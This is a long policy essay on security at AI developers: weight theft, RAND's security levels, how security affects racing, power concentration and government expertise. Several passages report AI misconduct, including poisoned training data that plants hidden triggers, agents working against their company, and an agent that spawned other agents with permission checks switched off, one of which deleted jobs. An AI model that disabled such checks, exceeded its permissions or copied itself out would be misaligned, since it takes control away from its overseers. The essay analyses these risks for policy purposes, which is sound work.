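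Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objected that under DiGiovanni's test a single probability assignment can override the result given by a thousand others. He proposed using degrees of preference instead. One possible score is the difference between the midpoints of two actions' ranges of expected values, divided by half the combined width of the ranges. If a safety measure's expected value ranges from −1 to +9 and the baseline is exactly 0, the score is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. If the lower limit is −9 instead, the score is 0. The score still depends heavily on the most extreme estimates, and Clifton doubted that anyone could say where those limits are.

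The three judges said the essays had not significantly changed their minds. This is weak evidence that the argument is sound, because DiGiovanni was one of the judges.

### Why inaction is no safer

If people can't weigh the distant effects of a security rule, they can't weigh those of having no rule either. DiGiovanni accepts this, and his argument gives an opponent of the six proposals no reason to prefer going without them.

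Some critics go further and say that, because we have to choose something, no two actions can be incomparable. DiGiovanni answers that having to choose doesn't create an impartial reason for the choice. We can still choose based on other values, such as honesty or compassion for people nearby.

DiGiovanni points out that incomparability also makes "robustly positive" a less useful label than it sounds. Suppose one programme's expected value ranges from +1 to +2 across the reasonable assignments, and another's ranges from −5 to +20. Only the first is robustly positive, but the second is better under some assignments, so the label alone doesn't give a funder enough reason to choose the first.

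### Shorter horizons and modest gains in knowledge

Wiblin suggested to Karnofsky that, at least for work such as alignment or security, the odds of doing more good than harm over 20 to 50 years might be 60/40, although he expected most of this work to make no difference. Karnofsky was inclined to agree that a smaller aim gives better odds. He added that people who want a small but reliable benefit should perhaps work on global poverty or farm animal welfare instead.

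DiGiovanni himself allows confident comparisons where people understand the mechanism well and have a record of success in similar cases. Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, replies that nobody knows where understanding becomes too coarse for a best guess. DiGiovanni puts the threshold where the verdict starts to depend on arbitrary choices about missing details. People could disagree about which choices are arbitrary, but a vague boundary doesn't make every case doubtful. For example, it is easier to predict whether a lock will stop a burglar than how it will affect the next million years.

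A shorter horizon changes the question, however. Evidence that a measure prevents thefts for five years doesn't show that its total effect is good. This is a serious problem for an impartial altruist, but less so for a government whose main duty is to people alive now and in the next few decades.

The last reply is that even a little more knowledge would help. Greaves and MacAskill suggest funding research into ways of influencing the far future, or saving money until a good opportunity appears. They calculate that even a 90% chance that a government misuses such a fund within a century works out to only about 2% a year, which investment returns could outweigh. But this calculation treats misuse only as lost money. Information about how to build or steal a powerful model can do harm in the wrong hands, so producing more of it isn't automatically good. DiGiovanni mentions saving resources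 as an option that might survive his argument, but he doesn't claim to have shown that it does.

Even if DiGiovanni is right, investigators can study particular effects of a measure over a few years. They can check whether a security standard reduces successful break-ins, whether a faster reporting deadline produces more useful reports, or whether graduates of a safety course go on to build more powerful models instead of working on safety. They can also look for harms and compare the results with the baseline. An impartial altruist who accepts the unawareness argument won't conclude from these results that a measure does more good than harm over the whole future, but a legislator deciding on a reporting law can still use them.

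## What stronger security at AI developers protects against

Stronger security is meant to stop people, and increasingly AI systems, from copying or altering a developer's models without permission. How much good this does depends on who would otherwise succeed and what they would do next.

### What attackers could take or change

The weights are usually the most valuable target. A thief who steals them avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra (RAND, *Securing AI Model Weights*, 2024).

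Someone who steals a model's weights also escapes the owner's safeguards. Anthropic's models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of a company document. Anthropic uses broader filters on Fable 5 to block dangerous requests, and lets only invited organisations use Mythos 5. The filters are separate from the weights, so anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would in effect have Mythos 5.

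Training methods are the knowledge needed to make a model, such as how to design its internal structure and make training cheaper. A rival that learns them still has to pay for the training, but can go on to build better models, which it couldn't learn to do from stolen weights alone. Former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that such secrets could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power.

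Methods are also harder to protect than weights, because an engineer can leave with a method memorized. The weights of a leading model can fill terabytes, and sending one terabyte over a connection limited to one megabyte per second would take more than 11 days. Aschenbrenner thinks companies could still keep the important details of their methods secret, because only a few dozen people need to know them and trading firms already protect ideas that someone could explain in an hour.

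An attacker might prefer to change a model rather than copy it. Someone who slips harmful examples into the training data can give the model a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a certain phrase. In some experiments, 250 documents were enough. In a policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) counts both theft of a model's weights and malicious changes to them as critical safety incidents.

### Outsiders, insiders and AI agents

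Outside thieves, from hobbyists to intelligence services, have to break in, while insiders already have some access. Insiders include employees, contractors and suppliers' staff, whom an outsider might bribe, threaten or place in the job. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors could use Anthropic's models through its platforms for collecting human feedback. In April 2026, some contractors exploited a flaw in one of these platforms and gained access to Mythos Preview, a restricted model, for about two weeks. They could query it but did not get its weights.

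AI agents are a newer kind of insider. Developers use them to write code and run experiments, so an agent may have many of a researcher's permissions and work much faster. Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* considers a company with hundreds of thousands of such agents, some of which deliberately work against it. Even if the agents only submit jobs to a computing system that humans control, they might run unauthorised copies of a model or corrupt the training data of its successors. The situation is worse if they also rewrite the software that enforces their own limits.

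Anthropic considers similar dangers in its risk reports. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists Anthropic's eight pathways to disaster, including a model copying itself out of the company and a model hiding flaws in code for a later model to exploit. He finds several of them cartoonish. He thinks that the recent trouble at OpenAI came mostly from agents doing damage while pursuing another goal, and that Anthropic's threat model doesn't cover this well.

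### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report "Securing AI Model Weights" draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine classes. Attackers can exploit faulty software, steal passwords, break access controls, or get around those controls by finding a forgotten copy on a less secure machine. They can use attacks specific to AI systems, such as collecting a model's answers to build an imitation of it. They can also intercept signals, enter buildings, compromise suppliers, or recruit and threaten staff.

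Many of these are separate ways to reach the same file, the model's weights. A company with excellent software security can still lose the weights to a bribed employee, so spending more on one defense doesn't make up for a weakness in another.

RAND defines its five security levels by the attacker that each should usually stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
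|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Access controls, a second check besides the password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, records of sensitive actions |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, corporate spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted software for using the weights, approval by several people |
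| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. One thing missing was a device that would hold the weights and answer requests without letting anyone copy the weights. Banks and other companies use similar devices to protect encryption keys, but nobody had made one suited to large AI models. Confidential computing, which protects data even while a computer is using it, existed but was not ready for this use. RAND also wanted isolated networks for training and research, and physical limits on how fast data could leave.

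The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels are therefore useful for comparing companies, but the claim that SL5 would keep out a determined state is an informed guess.

### Where developers stood in 2025 and 2026

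Aschenbrenner pointed out that in 2024 Google DeepMind placed itself at the bottom of its own five-step security scale, although he thought it might have had the best security of any AI company. A speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, later estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. The speaker stressed that companies don't publish this information.

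*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company aims to stop criminal groups, activist hackers and corporate spies. Anthropic does not claim to stop sophisticated insiders, or state attackers that combine several previously unknown software flaws, and says no frontier developer can stop them. This is close to RAND's SL3, though SL3 also covers disgruntled employees, some of whom Anthropic may regard as sophisticated insiders.

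Anthropic lists ten protections, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. It says that some of them have weaknesses, but has removed the details from the public version. This secrecy is reasonable, since a list of weaknesses would help thieves, but it means outsiders have to take much of what the company says on trust. Winter and Bullock note that the reporting rule the US government abandoned would have required developers to tell officials how they protect their weights.

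Work on the higher levels has started. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes an SL5 Task Force that is building prototypes and trying to make SL5 a standard that companies could adopt. In October 2026 Anthropic added the physical security of its data centres to its published goals.

### How likely theft is

The case for much stronger security starts from the premise that someone will probably steal a dangerous model if security stays as it is. In *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, Ladish and Heim argue that states will want these models for military and commercial reasons. A state that believes a model would give it an advantage has a motive to steal it, even if the belief is wrong. They also point out that weak attackers sometimes succeed. The people who hijacked celebrities' Twitter accounts in 2020 were probably teenagers, and the group that broke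 into the chip company Nvidia may have been too.

RAND counts one leak, and arguably two, that gave the public access to one of the most capable models of its time. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) also describes how American prosecutors charged a Chinese national with stealing AI technology from Google. But none of these cases involved a foreign state stealing the weights of a leading closed model, which is what the most expensive security is meant to prevent.

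Defenders reply that we shouldn't expect to hear about the most skillful thefts. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. This is a fair reason not to be reassured by the lack of known cases, but it isn't evidence that thefts have happened.

Rivals may also have easier options than stealing a model's weights. They can copy some of its skill by distillation, which means training a cheaper model on its answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers including Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). While distillation works, rivals have less need to steal weights. Anthropic is now making distillation harder by rewriting some of the text rivals would learn from and checking customers more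 closely, and it expects these measures to make theft more attractive by comparison.

### What thieves would do with a stolen model

Supporters also assume that a thief would be more reckless than the developer. Ladish and Heim say that the groups likely to steal a model are less responsible. A criminal who steals a model to avoid its safeguards has no reason to restore them. Aschenbrenner fears that a state could steal a model able to do AI research, then hurry to build something stronger without the developer's precautions.

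The premise that thieves would be reckless with a stolen model is more convincing for criminals than for states. A government that stole a powerful model would not want terrorists to have it, and might guard it more closely than the company did. The recklessness argument therefore best supports SL2 and SL3, which are aimed at criminals, and gives less support to the much more expensive levels above them. But even a careful government could lose the model to another thief or deliberately use it against other people.

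A thief also needs computers to run the model, but for small-scale use this isn't much of an obstacle. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model like GPT-4 cost less than $5 per million tokens, or about 750,000 words. Newer models may cost more, and running hundreds of thousands of copies to do AI research would take large data centres, which a wealthy state could afford but most criminals could not.

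### Holding a model back when open models are close behind

A developer that can't protect its model weights from theft can't reliably delay or withdraw a model. It can cut off customers who use the model over the internet, but it can't recall a stolen copy. Theft would also give outsiders access to models the developer had chosen to withhold. Anthropic, for example, kept Mythos 5 from general release because of its hacking ability. It also has a stronger system, called Model 2, that it does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

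The most serious objection is that anyone can download open-weight models that are nearly as capable as the closed models a thief might steal. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. The blogger who summarised Anthropic's report considers the open-weight GLM 5.3 already as capable as Mythos 5. If that is right, a thief would gain very little by stealing Mythos 5.

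A rough formula shows how the lag affects the value of security:

benefit = (fall in the chance of theft) × (months until an equally good open model appears) × (harm per month of use by the thief).

Suppose better security cuts the chance of theft from 30% to 10% (both numbers are invented), and there is a four-month lag between a model's release and the point when equally dangerous models are free to download. If the thief would have taken the model on its release day, security prevents on average 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 months of use by the thief, or none if there is no lag. If the thief would have taken it three months before release, security prevents 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 months. Security therefore can't achieve much if equally dangerous models are free to download soon after the theft would have happened.

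Supporters could reply that outsiders can test only the models they can reach, so comparisons of this kind probably leave out systems such as Model 2, whose theft might matter most. Models with similar general scores can also differ greatly in particular skills. Zvi reports that Model 2 is only about a month ahead of Mythos 5 on one general index, but scored 62.8% to Mythos 5's 50.3% on a test of how well a model could replace Anthropic's researchers.

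The lag may be short partly because rivals copy the leaders. If so, better security and better defences against distillation would lengthen it. It could also grow if open-weight developers stopped publishing their best models. Even four months can be useful if defenders have work to do in that time, but a developer gains little by delaying a model and doing nothing in the meantime. While Anthropic held back Mythos 5, for example, it ran a project to help secure important software.

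Leaked training methods weaken the case for stronger security in a similar way. If rivals learn how to make a model, protecting its weights only forces them to spend money and time on training. A developer would therefore need to protect both, but former employees can describe a method long after they leave.

### How long strong security would take

RAND thought developers could introduce most of its urgent recommendations within about a year. These included keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them. It said the measures needed against the most capable states might take around five years. Work that began in 2024 could then finish around 2029, slightly before the earliest median date *AI 2027* gave for AI matching top human experts. Arnold makes the same point more bluntly, comparing years of building with AI progress measured in months.

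Money may not be enough to protect a company's model weights. An expert told Aschenbrenner that even after a crash programme, a private company would probably lose its weights to China if China made the theft its top priority, and that only something like a government project could push the chance below 10%. One reader of Ladish and Heim's essay doubted that even a government project would keep spies off the staff, since American intelligence agencies haven't managed to. The reader suggested that any change to critical systems should need more approvals than the company could plausibly have spies. Attackers are also improving. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes hackers using AI to work faster and against more targets with fewer resources.

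Security short of SL5 can still be worthwhile. If a developer moves from SL2 to SL3, most criminal groups can no longer steal its model, even if a few intelligence services still could. With fewer thieves, the model might spread from fewer places. This helps even if nobody reaches SL5 in time, although it doesn't stop the attackers Aschenbrenner fears most.

Aschenbrenner argues that companies haven't already adopted this protection because security that slows one company by 10% puts it behind its competitors, even though the whole country gains if every company accepts the same delay. He adds that progress at 90% of full speed is better than a lead that rivals steal at once. That comparison makes the choice look too easy, because it assumes that weaker security would lose the entire lead. But his point about competition seems right, and it explains why a rule might achieve more than commercial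 interest. Much of the harm from a stolen model would also fall on people who are neither the company's owners nor its customers.

The delay would also affect safety work, because safety researchers and outside evaluators need access to the strongest systems. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people authorised to use the weights to a few dozen at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests that restricted software could let many people run experiments without being able to copy the weights. Redwood Research also points out that a company that suddenly rebuilds its data centres to make them more secure may need a lot of new code, which would introduce new flaws. Starting early would reduce that risk.

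Stronger security may also affect racing between countries and who ends up with power over AI. These effects are a separate question and could change the overall verdict.

### Benefits for people who doubt that rivals will steal

Stronger security has some benefits even if no rival wants the weights. Arnold cites a 2025 report in which the firm Gladstone AI found that some attacks costing less than $20,000 could shut down a data centre. An angry employee or a criminal demanding money might carry out such an attack. Protection against tampering also matters to anyone who relies on a model's answers. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began signing all its internal model traffic, which has so far caught one rare and harmless fault.

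The company's own agents are a more immediate reason for stronger security. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources, and the company was not recording the employee's use of AI. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those agents deleted many other jobs. Anthropic learned of the problem only because the jobs had disappeared. It thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this. New controls would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, though Anthropic still doesn't monitor all use of AI on sensitive computers.

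The case involved no thief and perhaps no bad intention, but ordinary security would still have helped. Developers can limit each agent's permissions, record what it does and require a person to approve dangerous actions. But monitoring works only on the activity it covers, and Anthropic's monitor checked 0.2% of the internal traffic in which the company's recent hacking incidents took place. Zvi notes that Anthropic discovered three break-ins by its models only when OpenAI's troubles prompted it to search its old tests.

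Measures against theft don't always prevent sabotage. A limit on outgoing data makes it hard to steal terabytes of weights, but it doesn't keep out a small batch of corrupted training data. Guards at the door can't stop an agent from deleting files it already has permission to delete. Someone who thinks foreign theft is unlikely should prioritize records, permissions, and checks on training data, and would have much less reason to pay for the isolated networks of SL5.

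## Whether stronger security speeds up racing or concentrates power

Security strong enough to keep out foreign intelligence services would also give each side in an AI race more reason to hurry. If nobody can steal the winner's model, each side has more to gain from winning and more to lose from losing.

### How security raises the stakes

Suppose two states are racing to build a powerful model. A state that has the model to itself gets W, and its rival gets L. With probability t, the loser steals the model soon after the winner finishes it, and then both get the same shared result, S. On average

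the winner gets (1 − t)W + tS, and the loser gets (1 − t)L + tS.

The shared result cancels when we subtract, so the stake in winning is

(1 − t)(W − L).

If W is 100 and L is −50, the stake is 30 when the chance of theft is 0.8 and 120 when it is 0.2. Better security makes winning four times as important, even though the model is no more powerful.

Now suppose a state could raise its chance of winning by 10 percentage points by skipping safety tests, and counts the extra danger as a loss of 8 points. Skipping the tests gains it only 3 points when the stake is 30 points, which is less than the loss, but 12 points when the stake is 120. In this example, the state skips the tests once the chance of theft falls below about 0.47.

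This argument comes from a short forum post, which described one plausible effect of better security. The post did not claim that this effect was likely or that better security was harmful overall.

The argument fits an older model of AI races by Armstrong and colleagues, described in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021). Each competitor chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Cutting safety makes a competitor more likely to win, which gives the others a reason to cut theirs. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, so e is how much more the winner gets. Theft would reduce this difference by a fraction t, to (1 − t)e.

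When one side improves its security, it can raise its rival's stake in winning the race more than its own. Suppose the shared result S is worth 60, and American developers cut the chance of theft from 0.8 to 0.2 while their rival's models remain as easy to steal as before. The American stake rises from 30 to 54, because keeping the model is worth only 40 points more than sharing it. The rival's stake rises further, from 30 to 96, because being shut out is 110 points worse than sharing.

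### An economic model of the race

The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives some idea of how much a valuable lead could speed up a race. In his model, three companies divide their computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes models more powerful. A company that finishes early is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company ruins them all. A company accepts another month of delay only if this lowers cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole race, by at least

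Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain, and κ measures how much the prize depends on arriving early. In Gan's main case, the required reduction is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If the companies had to follow a common rule, they would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25%, because none of them would fall behind a competitor.

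The table gives the results for the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Case in Gan's model | Computing power used to advance AI | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early arrival matters half as much | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Main case | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| An early arrival matters twice as much | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
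| Every company publishes its findings at once | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan's model doesn't include theft, but frequent theft would presumably make arriving early matter less. If so, better security would move the industry from the first row towards the third.

These numbers are not estimates of the real risk. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario and chose κ so that the companies would race at that speed. He also fixed safety research at 5% of each company's computing power and had each company choose a constant share for advancing AI. No company in the model can pull ahead and then slow down, so the model omits the main benefit supporters expect from a secure lead.

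### When a secure lead makes a race safer

The research group Forethought argues in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that protecting American model weights from China would probably reduce racing. A country with a larger lead has less reason to race, and strong security in effect enlarges the lead because the leader doesn't have to allow for theft. The leader can then spend part of its lead on safety.

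In an example from an online discussion, a leader has a model that can do most AI research. At full speed, the leader could use it to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, in eight months. A rival with a fifth of the computing power steals the model. The leader's best guess is that the rival needs 40 months to build superintelligence, but it can't rule out five, so it hurries. If the rival couldn't steal the model, it would first have to build its own version, which would take at least another 12 months. Even on its most pessimistic estimate, the leader would then have 17 months for work that takes eight, and could use the other nine for safety or negotiation.

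This works only if the security is in place before the theft. If a government secures a developer just after a rival has stolen its best model, the developer's next models will be protected, but the rival will already be close behind.

A rough calculation shows when the benefit of a secure lead outweighs the harm from racing. Let M be the length of the lead in months and s the share of it that the leader would spend on safety. Let k be the number of months of safety work that racing destroys for each point of stake. If security lowers the chance of theft by d, the change in safety work is

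d × [sM − k(W − L)] months.

Suppose the leader would spend half its lead on safety, and racing for the full stake of 150 points would eliminate three months of safety work. Cutting the chance of theft from 0.8 to 0.2 then adds 1.8 months of safety work if the lead is 12 months, but removes 0.6 months if the lead is four. The gain from protecting the lead equals the loss from racing when the lead is six months.

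In this calculation, stronger security makes the total effect larger but can't change its sign. The sign depends on how long the lead is, what the leader does with it, and how strongly rivals react. If the leader would use none of its lead for safety, security only makes the race worse. If everyone is already moving as fast as their chips and electricity allow, security helps, because higher stakes can't speed them up much.

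The legal scholar Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that AI capabilities spread too fast for any country to stay ahead. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If he is right, a lead is hardly worth racing for, but it also gives the leader little time to spend on safety.

There is also little evidence that a leader would choose to slow down. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, but only after its own agents had got out of control. Forethought adds that if the United States merged its AI projects to beat China, politicians might find it harder to slow down, even with a larger lead. A government that paid for extreme security for the same reason could face similar pressure to keep going.

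### Why weak security hasn't discouraged investment

The racing argument seems to imply that poor security would keep people from investing in AI. Peter Jordan made the argument in *Hot Take*, a forum post, then noticed that this didn't match what investors were doing. He thought states could almost certainly steal models from any of the three biggest AI companies, so investors should have expected to lose most of what they paid for. Yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion.

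Spending has grown since then. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Some of this pays for ordinary cloud services, but there is little sign that fear of theft is discouraging investment.

One explanation is that theft costs a company less than the argument assumes. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia couldn't sell access to a stolen model as cheaply as OpenAI, because it has fewer chips and fewer customers to spread its costs over. It would also learn little from the weights alone about how to make the next model. Much of the $725 billion goes to data centres, which nobody can copy. Film studios also spend hundreds of millions on films, even though the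 files are easy to copy.

Investors may also think theft is unlikely, or that the prize is large enough to justify the risk. If theft barely affects profits, preventing it gives companies little extra reason to race. But if the prize is so large that even a small chance of keeping it justifies the spending, better security could greatly increase what companies expect to gain from racing. Shortages of chips and electricity would still limit how much faster they could go.

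Banerjee thinks stealing an unreleased model could be much more valuable if it made a rival's AI research, say, five times faster. The racing argument is therefore stronger for states competing over such models than for companies selling today's products. Jordan himself says the case for more security is much stronger for people who mainly worry about misuse.

### Whether security concentrates power

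Security keeps a model under its owner's control, so the value of security depends partly on who owns the model. A company or government with the only copy of a very powerful model could have abilities that nobody else can check or match. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the extreme case in which the first project to build AGI effectively becomes a world government.

The danger of concentrating power is greater if a government merges its country's developers into one project. Supporters hope that a merged project would be easier to protect and would end the race among Western companies. Having fewer projects would also mean fewer chances for somebody to build a system that escapes human control.

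Forethought doubts that merging would do much for security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. But it would also be a more tempting target, so serious attacks might start earlier, before the defences were ready. If it grew very large, it might also be easier to attack, because foreign spies would have more people to try to recruit. For example, a merged project might have 1,000 employees, where three separate companies with 100 each would have had 300.

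Forethought's best guess is that merging AI projects into one would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. The merged project would have no competitors with the knowledge and motive to expose its wrongdoing. A few people could more easily give its models secret loyalties, meaning a hidden disposition to serve those people. Forethought also expects that promises to limit the project's power would be easy to abandon once it had no competitors.

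The authors say they are very uncertain, and put the risk of disaster from AI pursuing its own goals below 10%. Someone who thinks this risk is much higher might accept more concentration of power to reduce it. Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay on the dangers of a single project, grants that separate projects may find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

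Strong security doesn't require a merger, however. Forethought thinks the American government could provide it to several companies or make them adopt it. Some work would be robustly good with either one project or several, according to Forethought, for example research into better security. Such research could make strong security affordable for more companies. Otherwise, a strict standard might leave only the richest companies in the market.

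Forethought also suggests ways to share power while protecting the newest models. A government could require the leading developer to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It could also require the leader to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of its best model's effective computing power. The buyers would then need good security too.

### Guarding weights and limiting users

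Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to offer Mythos only to selected organisations brought the dispute over concentrated power into public policy. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), published by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that such restrictions give too much control to a few companies and American agencies. It also argues that they draw money and attention away from repairing vulnerable software, citing the US government's proposal to cut $700 million from its cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget.

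The Stimson Center accepts that restricting Mythos for a while may have been right, but expects the benefit to be brief, citing researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models are six to nine months behind the best closed ones. That estimate somewhat weakens the Center's own objection, because if anyone can download an equally capable model within a year, withholding Mythos gives Anthropic extra power for less than a year. The precedent could last longer, since less responsible companies might use it to justify restrictions that suit them.

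The Stimson Center's complaint is mostly about who may use a model rather than who can copy it. A developer can closely guard the weights while letting millions of people use the model. Anthropic did roughly this in June when it released Fable 5, the filtered version of Mythos 5.

But even if guarding weights excludes no customers at first, it lets the owner or the government exclude people later. Three days after the release, Amazon told the White House about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The government then banned foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic withdrew both for everyone because the rule was so hard to follow. Anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model would have kept it.

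Inside a company, it is harder to guard a model without limiting who works with it. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that wide access to the newest models greatly increases the risk of theft, although the most promising safety research often needs that access. If a company restricts access, only a small inner circle might end up knowing what its strongest model can do.

### Whether a rival would attack a secure project

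A rival that can't steal a model might try to stop its developer from finishing it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI, and that fear of sabotage could keep both sides from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. MAIM works only if each state's project remains vulnerable to the other, so Hendrycks and colleagues warn that security strong enough to keep out a superpower would raise the risk of escalation.

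The numbers from the racing example show why. If the leader finishes first, the rival can expect

(1 − t) × (−50) + t × 60 = −50 + 110t.

Waiting is worth +38 points to the rival when the chance of theft is 0.8 and −28 when it is 0.2. Suppose bombing the leader's data centres is worth −20, including the risk of war. The rival would then wait if the chance of theft is above about 0.27 and bomb if it is lower. If it could disrupt the project with a cyberattack worth −5, it would choose that over bombing. Security that prevents both theft and cyberattacks therefore leaves bombing as the rival's best choice.

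*Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches the same conclusion without the numbers. It argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) suggests that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

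Critics doubt that MAIM would keep the peace even between vulnerable projects:

- In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states can't observe each other's progress reliably enough.
- MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says deterrence needs a level of progress that rivals can detect and stop before more dangerous systems follow.
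- Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, questions the comparison with nuclear deterrence. He and Oscar Delaney also doubt that one state could gain a decisive advantage, since the United States and China are probably only months apart.
- Researchers at RAND point out that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or suffers an attack, so the threat might not deter it.

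Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself, and that MAIM would reduce them. They expect AI to need months or years of automated research before it becomes superintelligent, which would give rivals time to react. They also want states to discuss which kinds of research would provoke them, respond in small steps at first, and let inspectors into data centres. These measures would be useful, but it is unclear why states would agree to them while each hoped to win the race.

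If MAIM wouldn't work, leaving models vulnerable to preserve it gains nothing. But a frightened rival might still attack, even if MAIM fails as a deterrent. Poor information makes this danger harder to judge, because a government that can't see a rival's progress might attack a harmless project or fail to notice a dangerous one.

In an essay for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps blames most of the danger on a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives. She suggests that faster development could make relations between states more stable by shortening that period. It would also leave less time for safety work.

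However, a rival can learn about a model without stealing it. The leader could offer limited access to its best model, though a sceptical rival might suspect that it was seeing a weaker one. Anthropic's prototype for tracing an answer to a particular set of weights might help with this, but it couldn't prove that the leader had nothing stronger, so rivals would need inspections or spies to check.

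Protecting weights from theft also doesn't necessarily protect a project from every kind of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that large AI data centres produce too much heat to hide easily underground, and that states could interrupt the supply of advanced chips for months or years. So a rival that couldn't copy the model might still be able to slow the project without bombing it.

### Which security measures raise these worries

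Protection against criminals has little effect on a race between states. A gang that can't steal a model won't build its own or bomb a data centre, and a rival state can still steal the model almost as easily as before. RAND's SL2 and SL3 mostly provide this kind of protection. Limiting what a company's own AI agents may do and recording their actions also have little effect on a race. These measures don't determine which customers may use a model, so the worries about concentrating power mostly don't apply.

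SL4 and SL5 are different because they are meant to keep out the states most likely to race. They are most likely to make a race safer if the leader is well ahead and has a credible plan to use its lead to work on safety. They are most likely to make it more dangerous if the race is close, or if a rival discovers late that it can no longer steal what it expected to. Introducing the protection early and announcing it openly should reduce the risk of a late discovery, but it can't lengthen a short lead.

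Measures that hide a project's progress or protect its data centres from sabotage are the most likely to provoke an attack. Developers can avoid some of these measures. For example, limiting outgoing data protects the weights without hiding that the project exists or how far it has got. An isolated network is harder to classify because it prevents theft but also hinders cyberattacks. Before requiring one, a government would need to ask what its rivals could still see and what they could still do short of war.

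## Technical expertise inside government

A government needs technical experts to write a security standard for AI developers or to check that they follow it. Most of those experts work for the developers, so Winter and Bullock treat recruitment as the most important part of preparing a government for AI.

### Knowing and commanding

A government's technical capacity has four parts: staff who understand AI models, access to the models, secure channels for sharing what the staff find, and legal authority to act on it. Suppose a developer has built a model that can hack banks. Without skilled staff, officials can't confirm this. Without access, their staff can't test the model until it is on sale. Without a secure channel, the finding may never reach the people who protect banks, or it may reach criminals first. Without authority, officials can only ask the developer to delay the release.

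The first three parts let a government know what is happening, and the fourth lets it give orders. Most objections are to the orders, because information alone doesn't let a government close a company. But a government that knows more can also give more effective orders, so knowledge and power are harder to separate than they seem.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, divides the work into noticing risks early, changing policy quickly and containing the damage after an incident. It recommends contingency plans and regular emergency exercises with companies. Both require skilled people but hardly any new legal power.

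### The British, American and European institutions

Britain's AISI tests some models jointly with CAISI and also shares some of its own results with CAISI. Under the last two prime ministers, the British government has judged AISI partly by how many researchers AISI hires from leading AI companies.

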